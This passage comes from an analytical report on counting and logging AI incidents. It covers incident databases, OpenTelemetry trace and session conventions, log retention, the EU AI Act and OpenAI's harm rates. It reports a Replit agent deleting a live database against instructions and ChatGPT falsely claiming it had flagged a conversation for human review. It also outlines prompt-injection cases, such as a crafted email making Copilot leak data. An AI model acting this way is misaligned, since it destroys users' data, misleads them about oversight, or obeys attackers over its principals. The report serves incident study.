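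Before November 2024, the monitor used a different method, in which a model looked for sentences describing an AI incident that involved a pair of named things, such as a company and its product. According to the OECD, a sentence that begins "A Tesla Model S with Autopilot on failed to stop" and goes on to mention the person who died could yield three such pairs. The OECD has been relabelling its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, part of any change in the data around November 2024 could come from the switch.

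### Comparing and combining the databases

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many, and another 5,312 hazards. The gap will probably keep growing. OECD's description of its method gives two different figures for new entries, around 10 a day and around 30 a day. Even at 10 a day, the monitor would add about 3,650 entries a year, two and a half times the AI Incident Database's total.

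The AI Incident Database surely misses many incidents, because most of its material depends on people who happen to read an article and submit it. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. But the gap between it and the OECD monitor doesn't show that it misses five incidents out of six. The OECD monitor also has more duplicates and more entries based on articles about a general pattern. In addition, the AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident, while under OECD's definitions an event that could plausibly have led to harm is a hazard. Only an entry-by-entry comparison would show how much of the gap comes from better coverage.

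AIAAIC is closer in size to the AI Incident Database, and people also curate it by hand. Its second category, controversies, can include disputes in which nobody has established a specific harmful event. That could make it better suited to complaints about surveillance or secrecy, although someone has to object publicly before there is a controversy. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the fields in each database and found that AIAAIC gave only a year, while the AI Incident Database had fields for beginning and ending dates. Having only a year makes it harder to tell whether two entries describe the same event.

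MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to classify the database's reports, including rating severity for ten categories of harm. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises people to treat the trends as indicative. The tracker also uses the database's decisions about what counts as one incident. If both show a rise in fraud, for example, the two results are not independent evidence.

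Combining databases mixes their different rules for what counts as one incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the study of responses to incidents, used 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. It used one article per entry, so a heavily covered incident did not get extra weight within a database. But duplicates across databases remain, and any overall figure mostly reflects the OECD monitor's rules because 72 percent of the entries came from there.

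Duplicates across the databases make the study's total of 9,705 a poor estimate of the number of distinct incidents, but they can't distort percentages calculated within each database. The study extended an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk with new categories such as lawsuits, restrictions and denials. These made up 36.9 percent of the labels for the AI Incident Database, 37.1 percent for AIAAIC and 41.9 percent for the OECD monitor. The similarity of the three figures is reassuring, though the databases share many of the same stories. The study also used only the first linked article, which discards much of what the AI Incident Database gains by merging reports, since a lawsuit or fine will often appear only in later ones.

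### A registry with a stated counting unit

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues froze for analysis on 5 September 2026, covers AI agents and related systems. Its counting rules are unusually explicit. The unit is a record, which may stand for one event, one campaign, one coordinated security advisory or one distinct vulnerability. Several reports of the same event become one record, and so does a campaign with many malicious files. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

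The researchers searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic papers, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, titles, and combinations of vendor and date. A human curator reviewed each proposed match. Merging removed 115 candidates, or 19 percent, and left 487 records. The researchers kept another 52 leads out of the registry because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source. They published each merge decision so that others can check or reverse it.

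Kumar and colleagues then separated the records by how the event became public and by whether it had harmed anyone:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of field attacks and safety failures (89 percent), but in only 5 of the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations (2 percent). The figure for the whole registry, 38 percent, mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers had published half as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small proportion involving harm, it would have been about 53 percent, even though agents would have done no more damage.

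One prolific publisher can have a large effect on the measured rate of harm. Kumar and colleagues looked separately at the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and found actual harm in 24 percent. A single research site was the first source for 75 of these records, none of which involved actual harm. Excluding that site's records raises the figure to 31 percent, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

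The mixture of sources also explains most of the gap in harm rates between fully autonomous systems and assistants. Among these 336 records, harm occurred in 54 percent of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8 percent of those involving assistants, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations. In the field attacks and safety failures, harm occurred in 30 of 33 records of fully autonomous systems and 6 of 7 assistant records. Seven records are too few for a firm comparison, but they give little support to the idea that autonomy explains the gap.

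Most of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations would probably count as issues in the AI Incident Database, since Atherton and McGregor exclude demonstrations of an attack that nobody has used to cause harm. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. They have no evidence that it harmed a customer, so it counts as a record without actual harm. In another record, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. Counting both as incidents without labeling actual harm would hide the difference between a proven weakness and lost data.

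The registry still counts each event once, regardless of its size. One record is based on more than 30,000 downloads of a package and its use in company software, and another on code that ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented. Kumar and colleagues warn against assuming that each record represents the same number of affected people, or using the records to estimate how often agents fail.

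They recommend using the registry to check what safety tests leave out. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of AI agents, involve an attacker who hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None covers failures without an attacker, such as an agent deleting files on its own, which make up 92 of the registry's records. This check needs only a few clear examples of each type of failure, so uneven record sizes and missing incidents matter less.

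The labels warrant caution because one curator made or settled the original classifications, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. The researchers therefore have no measure of independent agreement. Their employer also sells security products for AI agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. The registry excludes non-generative systems that rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so a hiring tool like the one in Case D could fall outside it.

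### One failure under five sets of rules

A hypothetical AI agent manages stock records for small shops. During one week in March, it deletes the records of 40 shops, with no attacker involved. A local newspaper reports the first shop's loss on Monday, and a national newspaper mentions two more on Wednesday. Three weeks later, a trade magazine reports that the total is 40. The shops sue in September. In November, researchers publish a laboratory test in which similar agents deleted data in 2 percent of jobs.

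In the AI Incident Database, editors could treat the March failures as one episode, or record the first shop's failure as the incident and the others as variants. Either way, there would be one main incident, with the lawsuit attached. If one shop were a pharmacy that couldn't fill prescriptions, the editors might add a second record for it. They would classify the laboratory test as an "issue". MIT's tracker would use the same incident boundaries and add its ratings.

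The OECD monitor would probably group Monday's and Wednesday's articles into one entry. The trade magazine's article and the lawsuit would arrive after the four-day window, so each could become a separate entry. News coverage of the laboratory test might add a hazard, for a total of one to four entries. AIAAIC's curators would probably create one entry for the March failures, and might add another if the test caused a public dispute.

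The Agent Incident Registry would have one record for the deletions, labelled as a safety failure with actual harm. The laboratory test could qualify as a second record, a research demonstration without harm. Half of the records would then show actual harm, a proportion unrelated to how often the agent deletes data.

| Collection | Unit | Merge rule | Aggregate harm | Failures it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
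| AI Incident Database | A specific event or traceable episode | Editors join reports of one event and can group similar events as variants | An incident if editors can trace a deployment and its decisions; otherwise an issue | Publicised events with a clear victim |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard | Software groups articles for up to four days, then compares summaries | Can enter through news stories about a pattern | Stories that attract news coverage, especially repeatedly |
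| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Curators decide | Can enter as a controversy | Failures that cause public disputes |
| MIT tracker | An AI Incident Database incident | Same as the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | A curator reviews possible duplicates; a campaign gets one record | One record regardless of the number of victims; many ranking and eligibility systems excluded | Security flaws that researchers publish |

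A researcher who pooled the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor without removing duplicates would have at least three rows for the March failures. None of the three would list 40 separate incidents by default, even though 40 shops lost their records. To learn how many shops were affected, the researcher would have to read the trade magazine's article or ask the company for its logs.

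## Requests and sessions in system logs

If the owners of those 40 shops asked the company behind the stock agent for its logs, the records they received would depend on choices its engineers made long before the deletions. A production AI system can record the user's message, its response, the time, the model version, the tools it used, and session and account identifiers. Standard settings leave much of this out, and some companies delete the rest within weeks.

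### What a standard log entry contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software companies a common format for monitoring data. Its basic record is the span, which covers one timed operation, and the spans from one piece of work make up a trace. If a shopkeeper tells the stock agent to remove discontinued products, one span might cover the agent's whole run and contain a span for each call to the model and each command to the database. Each span carries the identifiers of its trace and of the span that started it, so an engineer can rebuild the order of events.

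A trace usually ends once the system has responded. When the shopkeeper sends another message, the system normally starts a new trace, and a conversation identifier has to connect the two. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the fields for calls to models and tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for session* covers sessions in the app that the user sees. Each field has a requirement level:

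| Information | Requirement level | What analysts can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation and AI provider | Required for model calls | Separate chats from other operations |
| Type of error | Required if the operation failed | Count crashes by cause |
| Model requested | Required if available | Compare models |
| Conversation identifier | Required when available | Group requests into conversations |
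| Agent's name and version | Required when available | See which agent acted |
| Exact model that responded | Recommended | Notice that the provider has changed the model |
| Tool's name | Recommended | See which tool the agent used |
| Prompts, responses, tool inputs and results | Opt-in | Judge whether an answer was wrong or an action harmful |
| Session identifier and link to the previous session | Opt-in | Follow activity within and across visits |

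OpenTelemetry requires a conversation identifier only "when available", so requests can be logged without one. Logging software can fill in the identifier if the AI provider or a programming framework keeps the chat history. But many applications keep the history themselves and send it again with each request, and OpenTelemetry says only that their developers "may" add an identifier. The fields for a model call also don't include one for the user's account, so a company that wants to group requests by user has to add it.

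The last two rows of the table matter most for finding failures. OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and responses by default because they are sensitive and often large. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, developers who use the logging library for OpenAI's models have to turn on this recording explicitly. If New York had run MyCity with these defaults, the log would have shown that someone asked a question at 10:15 and how long the answer was, but nobody could have used it to check the legal advice.

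Recording the text creates a counting problem, because the input to the model normally includes the chat so far. If a user writes something abusive in the first of ten requests in a chat, it appears in the input of all ten. A search of the log for it will return ten entries for one message, unless the search covers only the newest message in each request.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. The table shows the levels before the move. Newer versions add operations such as planning and the use of stored memory. According to a talk description for Observability Summit North America (2026), real-world adoption is uneven. Two companies that both say they follow OpenTelemetry may therefore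 be able to answer quite different questions from their logs.

### Failures that show in a single request

A reviewer can sometimes identify a failure from a single request. A crash leaves an error type in the span. A classifier can recognise a racist joke or instructions for making explosives from the text alone, and software can block the response before the user sees it. A simple rule can also stop an agent's command to delete a whole database. The big practical advantage of checking single requests is that the checks can run before any harm occurs.

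The error field doesn't reliably indicate harm, though. When the stock agent deleted the shops' records, the database probably did what the agent told it to, so the log would show successful operations. By default, the log might name the tool but would leave out what the agent had deleted.

Classifiers that see one message at a time can also misjudge its purpose. Zeng and colleagues studied conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled each message in isolation. They examined 223 user messages that the tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that their own list of hostile phrases had missed. Only 8.1 percent attacked the chatbot. Most of the rest asked it to write something toxic, which may be a separate problem. A company that counted these flags as abuse of its chatbot would overcount about twelvefold in this group.

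In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared two toxicity classifiers on 142,808 conversations, containing 660,293 turns, that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. Detoxify flagged 4.1 percent of the users' turns and 1.6 percent of the chatbots'. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of the users' turns and 3.2 percent of the chatbots', which would make the chatbots slightly more toxic than the users.

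The classifiers also ranked the chatbots differently. Detoxify flagged 6.4 percent of Claude's turns, the highest rate of the five, and 3.7 percent of Grok's. OpenAI's tool flagged Grok most often, at 6.3 percent, and Claude at 3.1 percent. Claude's figures are less certain because the collection has only 946 Claude conversations, but the ranking clearly depends on the detector even when the unit stays the same. People also choose which chats to share, and private ones may be better or worse.

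### Failures that need the whole session

Yan and colleagues then looked at whole conversations. For each one, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's turns and, separately, of the chatbot's turns. The correlation between the two averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.66, depending on the platform and classifier, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that toxic users elicit toxic responses.

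The averages can't establish this because they leave out the order of the messages. The same correlation would appear if the chatbot became abusive first and provoked the user, or if a user pasted in an abusive email and asked for a translation.

Zeng and colleagues kept the order of the messages, which let them find the reversal described earlier. Across 24 models, the correlation between apologies and hostility after a response was −0.47, meaning that more apologetic models tended to receive less hostility. An analyst can find this with only the name of the model and a flag on each request. Finding that hostility tends to follow an apology also requires a conversation identifier and the order of the messages. A company without these would see only the first, more reassuring result.

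Within conversations, the odds of a hostile next message were higher after an apology, by 56 percent as measured by the researchers' list of phrases and by 119 percent as measured by OpenAI's tool. These estimates control for factors such as the length of the previous response and whether the chatbot had refused a request. When the researchers also controlled for whether the user's previous message had been hostile, the increases fell to 25 and 64 percent. Much of the pattern therefore comes from users who were already angry. The rest could reflect difficult conversations that produce both apologies and anger, because the study did not assign apologies at random.

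In the same study, the rates of pressure and hostility changed over the course of conversations, which a single average would not show. Attempts to pressure the chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its rules, appeared in 1.14 percent of first messages, 0.53 percent of second messages and 0.74 percent of twelfth messages. Insults, threats and other hostility rose from 0.84 percent of first messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the hostility rate still rose, from 0.53 percent at the second message to 1.25 percent at the twelfth, so the increase was not simply due to angry users staying longer.

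The measured levels of insults and profanity are unreliable, because an AI judge confirmed only 30 percent of a sample of flagged insults and 11.5 percent of flagged profanity. The rise in flags as conversations go on is more informative, unless false alarms also become more common.

Chatbots can also drift during a conversation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, a language model played one of six vulnerable people, all of whom were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide, and talked to one of eight chatbot configurations. Another model flagged harmful behaviours in the chatbot's responses, such as confirming hopeless beliefs or discouraging the person from relying on other people, and could give one response several flags.

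Companion apps, which present the chatbot as a friend or partner, averaged 15.1 flags per conversation. General chatbots averaged 5.0. But the general chatbots differed greatly from one another, and how bad the best of them look depends on how one scores a session:

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least one flag | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
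| GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Claude's flags were concentrated in some conversations, so Liao and colleagues seem too generous in describing the flags for these two chatbots as isolated mistakes. Claude averaged 1.4 flags per conversation. If these had fallen at random, about 75 percent of conversations would have had at least one flag and only 1.4 percent would have had five or more. The actual figures were 46.7 and 10.0 percent. Several flags on one response could explain part of this, and some of the simulated people may have been harder to help. Even so, a reviewer should read the worst tenth of those conversations before treating the problem as occasional.

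For the companion app Replika, the average rose from 6.0 flags when the person had suicidal thoughts to 18.0 when they were planning suicide. The researchers caution that the judge might be more sensitive to explicit content. Each simulation also lasted only one conversation, so it couldn't show a person becoming dependent over several weeks.

Some harmful sessions contain no response that should be flagged. Someone anxious about their heart might ask a chatbot for reassurance thirty times in one night. Each response could be kind and medically accurate, but a doctor would be worried by the thirtieth request. A classifier that judges each response separately would pass all thirty, while a reviewer might find the pattern by counting similar questions within a session.

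Agents create a similar problem when they combine permitted steps into a harmful sequence. An office assistant may have permission to read email, look up company files and send information to customers. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions, the assistant could follow them and send the stranger confidential data. Each step might pass its own check, but a reviewer who has the whole sequence can see that the assistant looked up the files because of the stranger's email.

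### Where a session begins and ends

In OpenTelemetry's session conventions, a session typically ends after a period of inactivity, and the app gives the next one a new identifier. Its generative AI conventions treat a session as another name for a conversation. If a user returns to an old chat after a month and the chat keeps its conversation identifier, the activity would count as two sessions under the first definition and one under the second.

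Someone studying how long people use a chatbot at a stretch needs to separate the two visits, while someone looking for a change in its advice needs to join them. The second person also needs the model version, because the company may have replaced the model during the month. The app can link the visits by recording the previous session's identifier, but this is optional.

Memory between chats is harder, because a mistake saved in one conversation can cause harm in another, as with the agent that misread Monday's notes on Thursday. Wang notes that the newer conventions cover memory operations, but logging the use of a saved fact would help only if the log also identified the conversation in which the system saved it.

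In a related example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the log of an agent using a web browser may consist of screenshots of the pages it visited. The screenshots won't show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data collection policy in an earlier session, even if that choice affected what the website did later.

A single task can also involve many requests and several agents. If a main agent delegates work to four others, and each of the five calls a model 30 times, the task involves 150 requests. One destructive command then counts as a failure in 1 of 150 requests, 1 of 5 agents or 1 of 1 tasks. Shared trace identifiers can link the requests to the same task, but only if every component passes them on.

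In practice, this linking can be improvised. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the open-source web publishing software Drupal, describes a system that gave a main agent and its helpers the same thread identifier. The system stored the identifier inside a text label, so every tool that displayed the logs had to extract it and regroup the requests. When developers introduced a new kind of label, none of the existing tools read it. The data needed to reconstruct the task existed, but dashboards would still have shown separate calls.

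Reconstructing an incident from logs is harder when several companies run the components. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logs among the barriers to monitoring. It cites one researcher's point that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. An investigator may know that two agents changed the same file without being certain which acted first.

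No single definition of a session fits all these cases well, so it is better to record separate identifiers for the conversation, the visit and the agent's task, along with the source of any stored memory. Analysts should say which grouping they used, because a reported halving of harmful sessions might only mean that an app had extended its timeout and merged short visits into longer ones.

### What an investigator needs afterwards

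Finding a bad session is only the start, because investigators also want to know why it went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups possible causes into three categories:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions or the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
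- Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out.

The last category describes the agent's behavior, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. One incident can have causes in all three categories. The stock agent might have had excessive database permissions, received a vague instruction about "old items", and then misidentified the items the shopkeeper meant.

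The paper recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents preserve three kinds of evidence. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including safety filters and any additional models. System documentation should include the exact version and a history of changes. Information about tools should include what the agent tried to do, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the action. For the stock agent, this would include a copy of the shops' records from before the deletion, which would also show how many records the agent destroyed.

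Investigators should have timestamps, locations, model identifiers, and anonymised user and session identifiers alongside the text. According to the paper, this metadata can help identify causes in all three categories, whereas users' prompts mainly help with contextual ones. The model's written reasoning can also help with all three, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

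The paper distinguishes between what belongs in an incident report and what a company should only keep. A report might contain redacted logs, the model version and a description of the tools. The company would store the complete logs and give them to investigators if the incident deserved a closer look. This compromise is sensible because a public database could never publish private conversations in full, but it relies on someone requesting the logs before the company deletes them.

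The paper supports the framework mostly by arguing from cases. One is the email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where public documents did not explain exactly why the assistant's defences had failed. Detailed logs would narrow down the possible explanations. The paper does not test how often investigators with such logs identify the right cause, or which parts of the logs they could do without.

### Retention and sampling

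*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The paper recommends that companies similarly keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when they need to investigate. It also suggests keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as agents making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

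Deleting most logs after 30 days saves storage and protects privacy, but it also determines which failures investigators can find later. The text that remains comes mainly from requests that a detector has flagged. Chats that slowly made someone dependent would disappear first, because no single response looked wrong. The stock agent's logs from March might also be gone by the time the shops sued in September, unless someone had reported the problem early enough for the company to preserve them.

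OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers agreements under which they don't store data by default. The paper accepts that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggests strict conditions for approval to reduce misuse. The customer may still keep its own logs. A hospital, for example, could store its conversations securely and prevent the AI company from storing them. Only the hospital could then investigate, and the AI company could not compare the hospital's failures with those of other customers.

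Sampling causes a different kind of loss. A company that keeps a random 10 percent of requests to reduce costs can still estimate the rate of a common error, but it has a 90 percent chance of losing any particular request, such as one in which an agent deleted a database. Sampling also breaks up sessions. For a conversation of ten requests, the chance that at least two are kept is only about 26 percent.

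The company could instead keep every request from a random 10 percent of conversations. It would store about the same amount of data and could still study drift within the conversations it kept. OpenTelemetry's conventions list the fields that can matter when software decides whether to keep a span, such as the model and the type of operation. The list doesn't include the conversation identifier, so developers who want to sample by conversation may have to set that up themselves. The conventions do allow software to save prompts and responses separately even when it discards the span.

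### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and notice substantial changes to it. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

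The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act refers to "events" without saying whether an event is a request, a session or something else. It is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which is close to a record of a session. They must also show the database searched, the input data for any search that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Since input data is required only for matches, an investigator may be unable to recheck faces that the system failed to recognise.

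The hiring tool in Case D would fall under these rules. Six months of logs could show every refusal, but the general requirement in Article 12 doesn't mention the applicants' sex or ethnicity, which analysts would need in order to detect unequal treatment. Most general chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, so these articles usually wouldn't require a company to keep the conversations in Case C. The Act has separate duties to report serious incidents.

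### How much linkage is worth having

Rao and colleagues describe what practitioners see as the main obstacles to better monitoring. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained about the cost of comprehensive monitoring and the difficulty of tracking performance over long periods. One asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs while protecting privacy. This is good evidence of practitioners' concerns, but it doesn't measure what each kind of logging costs or how many failures it finds.

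The storage cost depends mostly on the text. Chatbot responses in the collection by Yan and colleagues averaged 1,115 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or several thousand characters in English. A typical random identifier has 36 characters. Storage costs are therefore a good reason to delete old conversations but a weak reason to omit the identifiers that connect requests. Connecting logs across several companies is more expensive, because engineers have to agree on a format and maintain it.

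Privacy is a stronger objection to linkage. A single anonymous question about a rash reveals little, but forty linked questions about a rash, a divorce and a small town's bus timetable could identify the person who asked them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can expose its user even if the identifier itself reveals nothing. Replacing names with random codes therefore helps but doesn't make a linked log anonymous.

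A company could reduce the risk by keeping some kinds of data longer than others. It might delete most text after 30 days but keep the random identifiers, times, model versions and classifier results for a year. The remaining data would be enough to distinguish scattered failures from those concentrated among a few users, as in Cases A and B. The company could also store the text separately with stricter access controls, as OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive data.

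Once the text is deleted under this plan, nobody can run a new detector on it. If researchers discover a better sign of dependence next year, the old classifier results may be useless. A company could keep a small random sample of complete conversations to run new detectors on, with a clear notice to users and a fixed deletion date. But the harm in Case C builds up over many conversations, so to find it the company would have to keep everything from a sample of accounts. It would also have to keep the identifier that links one person's activity over months, which is the most revealing identifier in the log.

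## Users and other people affected

An identifier that links months of activity belongs to an account, which is only a login. The account's user may not be the person affected, as with the tenants in the MyCity case. The complainant, who tells a company, court, regulator or reporter about the harm, may be a third person. One person can also fill all three roles, such as a customer who loses money through a chatbot's bad advice and writes to the company.

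### Who appears in the record

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through message groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that the girls never used the app, so safeguards that depend on the user could not have protected them. The app's own logs would have covered only the students who made the images, and every request would probably have looked like a success.

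Shared accounts cause a different problem, because a count can miss one of the people using them. Suppose two parents and their 15-year-old daughter share a ChatGPT account, and the daughter asks it at night how to eat less. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company moves people to a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes this as an account-wide setting. If the parents' questions about taxes outweighed the daughter's messages in the estimate, which could happen, she would get the adult version and a count of distressed teenagers would leave her out.

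One person can also be harmed across several products. Suppose three companies each investigate an account after three worrying messages in a week. If a teenager sends two such messages to each company's chatbot in the same week, none of the companies investigates, even though he has sent six in total.

Many people use chatbots from more than one company. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Scientific American, 59 percent of US teenagers used ChatGPT, 23 percent used Gemini and 20 percent used Meta AI. These figures add up to 102 percent, but Gizmodo reports that only 64 percent used any chatbot. Adding up the three companies' teenage users would therefore overstate the number of people by at least 59 percent.

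Asking people directly avoids this double counting. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 percent of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Gizmodo reports OpenAI's finding that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages came from people using it as a therapist or friend. The figures cover different groups and periods, but they could both be right even for the same teenagers, because someone who asked for comfort once and sent 500 other messages would count fully in the first figure and barely affect the second.

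The table gives hypothetical numbers for the three situations:

| Case | Accounts | Users | Affected people | Complainants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student makes fake nude images of 12 classmates, and one parent from each of four families goes to the police | 1 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Three relatives share an account, and the one who gets harmful diet advice tells nobody | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A teenager gets harmful advice from three chatbots, and his father complains to one company | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

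Complaints are an especially poor guide to who was harmed, because some people who were harmed can't complain. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. After her death, her mother spoke publicly about the conversations.

Others may wrongly believe that they have complained. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT repeatedly told a user named Brooks that it had flagged his conversation for human review as a serious incident, which it had no ability to do. Courts can also combine complaints. OpenAI wrote that a court had coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. A count of proceedings would stay at one as those cases arrived.

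### OpenAI's rates by user and by message

OpenAI has published rates for the same problems in two units. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
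| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

As in Case A, the user shares are higher because a single worrying message can be enough to include a user. The size of the gap depends on how often the affected users send such messages:

flagged messages per flagged user = average messages per user × (share of messages ÷ share of users)

If the average user sends 30 messages a week, a user with signs of psychosis or mania sends about four messages a week that show those signs, and a user with signs of emotional attachment sends about six. These estimates are rough, and rounding alone means the first figure could be anything from two to seven.

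The formula doesn't work for OpenAI's suicide figures because they use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The gap between the two figures would be wider if both used the same definition.

The choice of unit also changes how serious the problem sounds. One message in 10,000 seems negligible, but The Decoder calculated that 560,000 of about 800 million weekly users could be showing signs of psychosis or mania. The figures for suicide and emotional attachment are 1.2 million each. These numbers can't be added because some people show more than one kind of sign.

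All the rates are sensitive to false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, false alarms could account for the whole 0.01 percent.

### What a weekly window hides

A weekly count includes each user once, however many alarming conversations they have that week, but it can include the same person again in later weeks. Suppose the 0.15 percent rate for signs of suicide risk holds every week for a year among a fixed group of 800 million weekly users. The yearly total is 1.2 million people if the same users show signs every week, and 62.4 million, or 7.8 percent of users, if no one does so in more than one week.

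In epidemiological terms, these two situations have the same prevalence (the share of people with a condition at a given time) but different incidence (the rate of new cases). The first would require lasting help for a relatively small group, and the second brief help for a much larger one. A company can't tell the two situations apart without following accounts from week to week, and anyone who turns a weekly rate into a yearly total has to guess.

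In either unit, the rates count signs in conversations rather than harm, so a suicidal person whom the chatbot helped counts the same as one whose condition it made worse. Someone who seemed well and received dangerous advice might not count at all. OpenAI also estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 percent less common, but it didn't say how common they had been in ordinary use. Even experts often disagree about what a good response is. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

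Still, imperfect rates are much better than none. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that the company failed to see how widespread disturbing conversations were. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

OpenAI's more recent *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) uses the same unit for different purposes. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a single week. A teenager who asks one homework question that week is counted, so the figure doesn't show how teenagers spend most of their time with ChatGPT.

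In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average can be low even if some teenagers use ChatGPT very heavily. If 2 percent of them spent three hours a day on it, they would add less than four minutes to the average. Neither figure is an update to the 2025 rates for suicide or emotional attachment.

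### Children in public incident records

Public incident records can include people who never used a system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, collected 1,331 incidents in which AI had plausibly harmed or endangered someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, after excluding duplicates and speculation without an observed event. The OECD monitor's rules therefore shaped 86 percent of the collection.

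After a pilot round, two researchers independently labelled each incident and then settled their disagreements. They gave each incident one label for harm to an individual, one for wider harm to society and one for its main cause. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, so the researchers treat their findings on causes as provisional.

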